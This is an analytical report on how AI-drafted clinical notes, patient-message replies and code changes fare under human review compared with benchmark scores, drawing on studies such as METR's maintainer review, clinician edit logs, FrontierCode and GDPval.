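Warnings about particular cases have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 physicians with AI training, who worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians in the treatment group were told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from three other language models.

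The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial with GPT-4o, faulty advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so if the loss was similar here, the cues recovered roughly half of it. The same physicians received both cues, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the benchmark figure. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the gain, since it could single out the faulty cases, while the benchmark figure was the same for all six. The light could still turn green on a wrong answer if the three other models made the same mistake.

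## What it takes to correct AI drafts in health care

A reviewer who notices an error still has to correct it. Hospitals are a good place to study correction because their record systems can keep the AI's draft, the version the clinician approved, and a log of the time between the two. Most of the evidence concerns tools that draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's website or app, and AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note.

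### Measures of correction

Studies of these tools report up to four things: how many drafts people use, how much they change them, how long this takes, and how many errors remain.

Edit distance is the number of words that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. For example, turning "Take two tablets every morning" into "Take one tablet every morning with food" takes two replacements and two insertions, so the edit distance is four words. Researchers often divide this number by the length of the text to compare short drafts with long ones.

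Edit distance gives every word the same weight. In an example from *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a clinician changed the draft's "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy medicine, to "500 mg". This edit counts as two words, but without it the record would have no usable dose. Rewriting a courteous opening sentence could count as ten words and make no difference to the patient's care.

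Editing time is closer to what an employer pays for. Logs can overstate it because they keep counting when a clinician turns to something else, and they can't cleanly separate time spent checking a draft from time spent fixing it. The errors that remain after editing matter most, but they are the hardest to count because someone has to compare the finished text with a recording or another reliable source. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites one such comparison, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review found that measures of editing burden were uncommon.

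Few edits can mean that an AI scribe made few errors or that clinicians missed them. Suppose two AI scribes each draft 1,000 notes. The first makes errors in 20 notes, and clinicians correct all 20. The second makes errors in 200, and clinicians correct only 20. The edit logs look the same, but 180 of the second scribe's notes go into the records with errors.

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. In the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. They also rated the quality of 356 drafts. They had no concerns about 68%, but 5.3% contained an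 error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

About 60 of the 7,545 notes would have gone into the records with a serious error if physicians were as likely to leave a note with such an error unedited as any other note, and none would have if they left only good drafts unedited. The team did not report which edits and ratings belonged to the same notes, so the true number could be anywhere in this range, or higher if physicians edited notes but missed the serious errors in them. In the experiment with planted errors in message drafts, some physicians edited the drafts but missed the errors.

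Heavy editing is just as ambiguous. Ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave the top score to all 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors changed 8%. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, probably as much because of their habits as because of the scribe. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that are heavily edited or unedited. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the scribe has improved or that physicians have stopped reading carefully, so someone would still have to check a sample of the notes.

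### Draft replies in use

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff could start from the AI's draft or write their own reply, and they used the draft 19.4% of the time. Improving the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

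The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so for simpler messages, which could explain some of the 24-second difference.

The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, so only about 20 of every 100 drafts were for messages that got one. If the 19.4% refers to the share of replies that used a draft, staff used about four drafts per 100 messages and saved 24 seconds on each, or about a minute and a half in total. Spending just one second on each of the 96 unused drafts would have cancelled that saving. Even if the 19.4% refers to all messages, about six seconds per unused draft would have cancelled it. A benchmark of draft quality can't measure this lost time, because the loss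 depends on how often the tool writes drafts that nobody needs.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. GPT-4 wrote the drafts. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but they usually discarded nearly all of it. They kept a meaningful part, defined as a word match of at least 10%, in only 227 replies (25%). The share of drafts "used" therefore depends on the definition.

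| Median for each group | Blank reply | Draft mostly discarded | Draft partly or fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Seconds before starting to write | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds writing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 171 | 153 |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept the AI draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but they took 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they had more to read. The four-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. Clinicians who kept the draft sent longer replies, though the study didn't measure whether patients found these more useful.

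The hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, which may explain why clinicians discarded so many drafts. Current models would probably write better ones, and clinicians might then discard fewer. But they would still have to read each draft, and reading had taken up the time they saved on writing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) found a similar pattern among 122 physicians in San Diego. They spent longer reading messages and just as long replying, and their replies were longer.

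Neither study shows how many errors remained in the replies patients received. In a 2024 study described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, 7% of AI-written replies would have been unsafe if sent unedited.

### Text scores and editing effort

The Dutch team measured the match between drafts and final replies with BLEU, a score from 2002 for evaluating machine translation. The simple version they used is roughly the share of words in one text that also appear in another. Translators corrected machine output long before clinicians did, so translation researchers have had longer to consider whether such scores reflect an editor's work.

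A machine translation's score is a better guide to editing when researchers compare the translation with an edited version of itself, as the Dutch study did, because the score then reflects changes that someone actually made. If they compare it with a translation that somebody wrote independently, every legitimate difference in wording lowers the score, even where an editor would have changed nothing.

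Even then, BLEU was a poor guide to how long the editing took. Among the replies that kept part of the draft, those based on short drafts had a median BLEU score of 0.61 and took clinicians a median of 43 seconds to write. Those based on long drafts had a median score of 0.58 and took 145 seconds. The scores are almost equal because BLEU measures the proportion of words that match, while the time depends on how much text there is. A score could still help to compare drafts of similar length, but it can't replace timing the edits.

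### Whether better models need less editing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking editing to the choice of model. The Dartmouth College team had 146,000 conversations from a hospital's message system. It trained models on about 144,000 of them and drew its test messages from the rest. For privacy reasons, it tested the commercial models on only 100 partly artificial messages.

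Clinicians wrote their own replies rather than editing these drafts, and a language model estimated how much of each draft they would have kept. It looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft, then counted missing sentences as additions and leftover draft text as deletions. The model's decisions matched those of human annotators 96% of the time in a test with 50 examples. This shows that it can match sentences, but not that clinicians would have made those edits. Dartmouth says that measuring doctors' actual editing time is a task for future work (Kelly, 2026, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*).

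The best result from a commercial model came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions that listed what a good reply might contain. Its drafts covered 43% of the content in clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched anything the clinicians had written. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26 and interpret it as a 26% reduction in editing.

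That interpretation is too generous if it is taken to mean a 26% saving in work. Suppose the clinician wants to send ten sentences. At Gemini's average rates, the draft would have about 21 sentences, including about four of those ten. The clinician would have to write six sentences and delete 17, making 23 changes, compared with ten if they wrote the message from scratch. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, but the clinician has to read it first.

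The method can also exaggerate the editing needed, because it treats one clinician's reply as the only right answer. When the team used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24, so Gemini predicted a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague did. In practice, a clinician might be happy to send a colleague's reply with few changes.

The paper doesn't report the models' scores on medical tests, so it can't show whether models that do better on them need less editing. Two of its results suggest that any such relationship would be weak. First, which model scored higher depended on the instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.25 and Gemini 0.23 with minimal instructions, but Claude scored 0.22 and Gemini 0.26 with fuller ones. These differences may be due to chance, but if they are real, a single test score per model couldn't predict both rankings.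 Second, Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 0.25 after the team trained it on the hospital's own messages and on examples of better and worse replies.

The models also often failed to ask about symptoms, a mistake that tests of question answering are likely to miss. With minimal instructions, the three small models asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and offered a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians. A medical exam question supplies the relevant facts and is scored on the answer, while a patient's message often leaves out facts that the clinician has to ask for. Better instructions raised the commercial models' average agreement with clinicians on when to ask about symptoms from 0.36 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1.

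In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged how much editing drafts would need, without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale where lower is better, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.38. Drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 1.46 with GPT-4.1 and 1.41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that was not significant. The choice of tool mattered much more than the choice between these two models. However, the clinicians rated only 51 messages and did not edit them, so these scores are also estimates.

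### What clinicians add to visit notes

For AI scribes, researchers have compared drafts with the notes clinicians actually signed. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, did this for 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital in 2025. The scribe wrote about 44,600 words. Doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274, or eight words added for every word deleted. (These figures imply about 60,500 words in the final notes, but the paper reports 54,140, so the totals are approximate.)

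The additions suggest that the scribe's main fault was leaving things out. The team also used a language model to check the additions against the transcript of the consultation. By this check, the transcript already contained the information in 722 of the 872 additions (83%), and in over 95% of those to the doctor's overall impression of the case. In most cases, then, the scribe had the information but left it out of the note or included too little of it.

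The other 150 additions were not in the transcript, so a better summary of the conversation would not have included them. They may have come from test results, the patient's records or conclusions that the doctor never said aloud. The tool could include them only if it had access to other records or the doctor said more during the visit.

The number of additions is an imperfect measure of omissions. Some additions may be matters of taste or repeat a point that the draft already made in different words. More importantly, the edit log doesn't show omissions that the doctor didn't notice. The same problem affects the Davis pilot, where physicians found omissions in 18% of drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They typically rated the drafts about four hours after the visit and could report only the omissions they remembered or noticed.

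Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often dangerous. Physicians in the Davis pilot rated 9 of the 41 hallucinations as potentially serious, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found 44% of hallucinated sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions. In the Davis pilot, the two types produced similar numbers of potentially serious errors, although a count of all errors would make omissions look like the bigger problem.

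AI scribes should be tested for completeness as well as grounding, because a note can leave out half the consultation and still be grounded. Extraction tests come closer to measuring completeness if they penalise missing facts, but someone first has to decide which facts belong in the note.

Guo and colleagues found a different mix of corrections in 1,804 edits that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties made to 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Nearly half the edits replaced words, and insertions outnumbered deletions by only 556 to 393, so omissions were less dominant than in Melbourne. The team also grouped the edits into 713 passages. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses, with some passages counted in more than one category. Only 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded.

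Most of the changes therefore concerned clinical facts, though the drafts were not necessarily wrong each time. A hand surgeon, for example, replaced a general description of symptoms with measurements for each finger. The team did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it provides no evidence about errors in unedited notes.

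In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same institution to learn why they make such changes. Seventeen talked about correcting inaccuracies. In one case, the AI scribe had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Clinicians also added "pertinent negatives", symptoms they had asked about and the patient had denied. These are easy to leave out of a summary, but they show later readers which possibilities the clinician considered.

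More interviewees (25 of 30) mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. A neurosurgeon had to record how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because an insurer might otherwise refuse to approve an operation. Others changed firm diagnoses to "likely" ones because the scribe had dropped their caveats. So whether a draft needs correction depends partly on who will read it and what they require. A benchmark with one reference note can't cover every reader's requirements, and a draft that satisfies a family doctor may be inadequate for a surgeon.

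Clinicians also changed how they worked so that they would have less to correct later. When a patient pointed to a sore spot, some clinicians described its location aloud so that the scribe could record it. Others summarised the plan at the end of the visit. In edit logs, the scribe would appear to have improved, although some of the work had moved into the consultation. Guo and colleagues warn that using more medical jargon to help the scribe could confuse patients.

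### Time saved and time reported

Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the scribe saved 7.1 hours over the 248 visits, or about 1.7 minutes per note. They assumed, without timing anyone, that doctors would otherwise have typed notes of the same length at 52 words a minute, and that they read the drafts at 238 words a minute and made changes at typing speed. NexusMD.Ai, which supplied the scribe, is listed among the authors' affiliations.

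The weakest assumption is the reading speed, which is typical for adults reading ordinary text and allows about 45 seconds per draft. A doctor who stops to recall what the patient said or look up a test result will take longer. Reading and editing together take an estimated 2.3 minutes per note, but O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that pace, the scribe would have saved the Melbourne doctors no time, because typing the whole note would have taken 4.2 minutes by the same model. The simulated notes may have been longer, so the comparison shows only how sensitive the estimate is.

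Studies that use system logs generally find that clinicians spend less time on notes after they start using an AI scribe, but most of these studies have no control group. One trial compared two commercial scribes with usual care and found modest changes, with only one scribe doing better than usual care.

Clinicians' reports tend to be more favourable than the logs. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened. In the largest survey of scribe users that O'Kane and colleagues found, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Even if the scribes caused all of that fall, it wouldn't show how many minutes they saved. Clinicians can feel less burdened without saving time, because starting from a draft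 may take less mental effort than starting from a blank page. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest this as one reason clinicians kept opening drafts that didn't make them faster, but did not measure effort.

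## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The hospital studies had no benchmark scores for the drafts that clinicians edited. Software allows a more direct comparison, because programmers routinely check the same code with both automated tests and human review.

### Two verdicts on the same change

Anyone can read the code of an open-source project and propose a change to it in a pull request, which includes an explanation of what the change does. Automated tests run parts of the changed program and compare the results with the expected ones. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the change and either merges it into the official code or sends it back. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A maintainer also considers whether the change could cause trouble elsewhere and whether other programmers will understand it.

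SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard coding benchmark, uses only tests to grade code. Its 500 problems come from 12 projects, and each is a reported fault that somebody later fixed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the AI gets the report and the old code but not the tests. Its change must pass some tests that failed on the old code and others that check whether the rest of the program still works.

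In March 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept such changes. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to 95 of the benchmark's problems. The tests had passed 265 of these changes, and the other 31 were apparently failed changes that METR used to check the tests themselves. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

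### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points that maintainers disagree about.

METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 0.68. Its results imply that, of every 100 AI attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have accepted about 23. So

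gap before adjustment = 58 − 23 = 35 points

adjusted acceptance rate = 23 / 0.68 = 34%

gap after adjustment = 58 − 34 = 24 points.

All the original human changes pass the tests, so the test score needs no adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed, or 58% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

The division is correct if maintainers accept 68% of the AI changes that are as good as the human ones and none of the worse ones. If they also accepted a tenth of the worse ones, only about 52% of the passing changes would be as good as the human ones, instead of 58%. The 68% baseline comes from 47 human changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers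 may also have recognised some of the human changes, because those changes were already part of the projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap look larger than it is.

METR reports in an appendix that the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the difference could reflect the projects' standards or how strict the individual reviewers were. An organisation with one contracts officer would have the same difficulty interpreting that officer's rejection rate.

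### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't properly fix the fault, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

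The reason for a rejection can affect how much work the correction takes. A maintainer may be able to tidy a clumsy but working change in minutes, while one based on a misunderstanding of the fault may have to be rewritten. Maintainers rated about a third of all AI attempts as more than 80% of the way to an acceptable change and accepted 23%, so roughly one attempt in ten fell just short. METR asked maintainers how long each review took but didn't report the times with its results, so the study can't show how much work these near misses would have needed.

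The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the fault. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

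The models therefore rank differently under the two verdicts. METR converted each verdict into a time horizon, the task length (measured by how long a person takes) at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
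| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results and joint last by maintainers' judgments. The rank correlation between the two horizons is only about 0.5. Both horizons are rough estimates, because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, a buyer comparing the last three models would have seen almost the same test score for each, even though maintainers judged one of them considerably worse.

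The evidence that maintainers' acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores is weaker. After adjustment, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, acceptance was estimated to be rising faster than the test score. The data are consistent with a gap that is widening, steady or slowly closing.

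### How far the maintainer study reaches

Each AI had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't satisfy maintainers, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also says that benchmarks provide some useful information and can help compare models.

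The review differed from normal practice in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Maintainers worked with old versions of the code and without their usual automated checks. METR told them that the changes had passed tests, which may have made them more trusting. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which a project would normally expect a contributor to supply. Maintainers saw several solutions to the same fault, which might have made them stricter or more lenient as they went, but METR found no sign of this.

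The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the 24-point gap is an outdated estimate for current tools. When the study came out, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder. Maintainers' acceptance rate could plausibly rise that quickly, but the gap between it and the test score wouldn't necessarily close, because the test score rises as well.

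### Tests that reject correct code

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Its own check supported this, because maintainers found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change on only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found many more faulty tests when it audited 138 of the benchmark's hardest problems, which its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they concluded that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

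The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignored some information about the types of data they use. The tests required a new function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three faults.

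OpenAI's finding and METR's are compatible. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's 27 were a small convenience sample. The standards also differ, since a change that OpenAI's engineers would call functionally correct may still be too untidy to merge. A test can therefore be wrong to reject a change that a maintainer would still have good reason to reject.

The audited flaws affect 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. If nobody could solve those without knowing the hidden requirements, an AI relying only on the descriptions could score at most about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. Some of the recent gains also came from memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3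 Flash could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions. A model that has memorised an answer will not do as well on a company's private code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could do so partly because some tests accept partial fixes. Human reviewers named such incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

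A test score can be too low because the tests reject good changes, or too high because they accept bad ones, and these errors don't reliably cancel out. For the models METR studied, accepting bad changes was clearly the larger error. When a strong model scores near the top of an old benchmark, wrongly rejected changes make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

### Whether developers worked faster

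Maintainers' verdicts don't show whether AI saves time. METR tested this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), although the developers had expected it to speed them up. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

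The difference between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer may explain part of this. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an AI and reviewing its change, then starts again by hand if the change is unacceptable. With METR's average test score of 58%, a task would take 15 + 0.42 × 60, or about 40 minutes on average, a third less than by hand. With the unadjusted acceptance rate of 23%, it would take 15 + 0.77 × 60, or about 61 minutes, which saves nothing. In practice, developers repair many faulty changes instead of discarding them, so the calculation exaggerates the loss. Even so, a buyer who bases a time estimate on a test score could expect AI to save time when it actually adds time.

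METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or worked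 on something else while waiting, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speed-up supports METR's suspicion, since developers were most likely to withhold those tasks. It also suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will help.

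The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about tools in late 2026. Any organisation that plans a similar trial could run into the problems METR had later, because once staff depend on a tool, it is hard to measure how they would do without it.

### A benchmark written by maintainers

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tries to grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, and the current version largely keeps its grading method. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important points of quality.

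The grader applies these requirements by running ordinary tests for correct behaviour and limiting how much code the AI may change. It also runs the AI's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. A language model judges style and readability. To avoid the "get_annotation" problem, another language model can adapt the tests to the names and wording the AI chose.

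In one task, the AI has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The program's output was correct, so the change would pass a test of behaviour. But the maintainer had made this fault a blocker, because if anyone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line of each long warning would go to the new destination and the rest would not.

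Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than the original and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that the AI should infer. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code, the AI should fix both. Leaving the second bug unfixed would be an error of omission, the kind that reviewers find hardest to notice, so these criteria are particularly useful to people who check code.

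| Model | Score on 2.0 (%) | Score on 1.1 (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The two versions of the benchmark rank the eight models in the table similarly, with a correlation of about 0.83, although SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. The scores changed far more than the rankings. The gap between second and third place grew from about 3 points on the old version to 14 on the new one.

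A change that fails any blocker gets zero, and the rest get a weighted share of the available points, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of a model's changes. A model could score 45% by clearing the blockers on 50% of tasks and earning 90% of the points on those, or by clearing them on 60% and earning 75%. The share of changes that clear every blocker is closer to an acceptance rate, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports it separately. It also notes that the models ran inside different agent programs, so part of any difference between models may come from those programs.

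### Measuring review or imitating it

FrontierCode imitates review by having software, instead of a maintainer, check each change against criteria that maintainers wrote in advance about what they would object to. This makes the benchmark repeatable, and it captures much more of a maintainer's judgement than tests do. But METR's maintainers rejected 32% of changes that they or other maintainers had already merged. FrontierCode removes that disagreement by applying one view of what is acceptable, but a colleague on the same project might have merged Claude's handling of the warnings.

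The criteria may also be stricter than real review. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle problems in the original. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted. Criteria that catch such problems can be a better test of whether code is sound than a maintainer's approval, but they can also be less useful for predicting that approval.

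To make the grading more accurate, Cognition had task authors try to get high scores with deliberately bad solutions and write valid alternatives to check that the criteria accepted them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. Their quality checks didn't include a test like METR's, in which maintainers judge AI-written and previously merged human changes without knowing which are which. Running one on a few hundred FrontierCode submissions would show how often the benchmark's grades match a maintainer's judgment, and whether they differ more often than two maintainers' judgments do.

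For an organisation that relies on staff to review code, FrontierCode gives a better estimate of how often a tool's output is faulty than SWE-bench Verified did. But like the all-pass score for documents, it doesn't measure how much work a rejected change would take to fix. A maintainer who saw Claude's warnings could ask for the remaining lines to go through the new function and merge the change the same day. FrontierCode gives that change a zero, the same score as a change that does nothing.

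## Benchmarks built from whole professional tasks

In software projects, maintainers accept or reject a finished change. Evaluators have looked for a similar verdict in other professions by assigning AI systems whole tasks, such as preparing a price quote or an advertisement, and judging the result. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all do this. CoworkerBench, released in November 2026, also tests how an AI behaves among colleagues.

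### Who writes the tasks and who judges the work

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks in its GDPval benchmark from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task is a request, often with reference files, and the AI has to deliver a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

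The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of projects that freelancers had already completed. The team bought the briefs, the input files and the freelancers' finished work. Evaluators decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief as well as the freelancer's does. The team first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

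Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between them. High agreement was likely even by chance, because almost every project failed when the benchmark came out. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Brand and Burnham (2026) review all three benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They explain that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the APEX-Agents tasks, then used AI to help make them harder. The AI under test works in a file system deliberately cluttered with duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. Another AI checks the reply against a list of required facts.

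| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 projects, mostly design, video, audio and 3D | 480 in banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual deliverable | Office files | Multimedia files | Text |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators | AI with a checklist |
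| Top score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | |
| Latest top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

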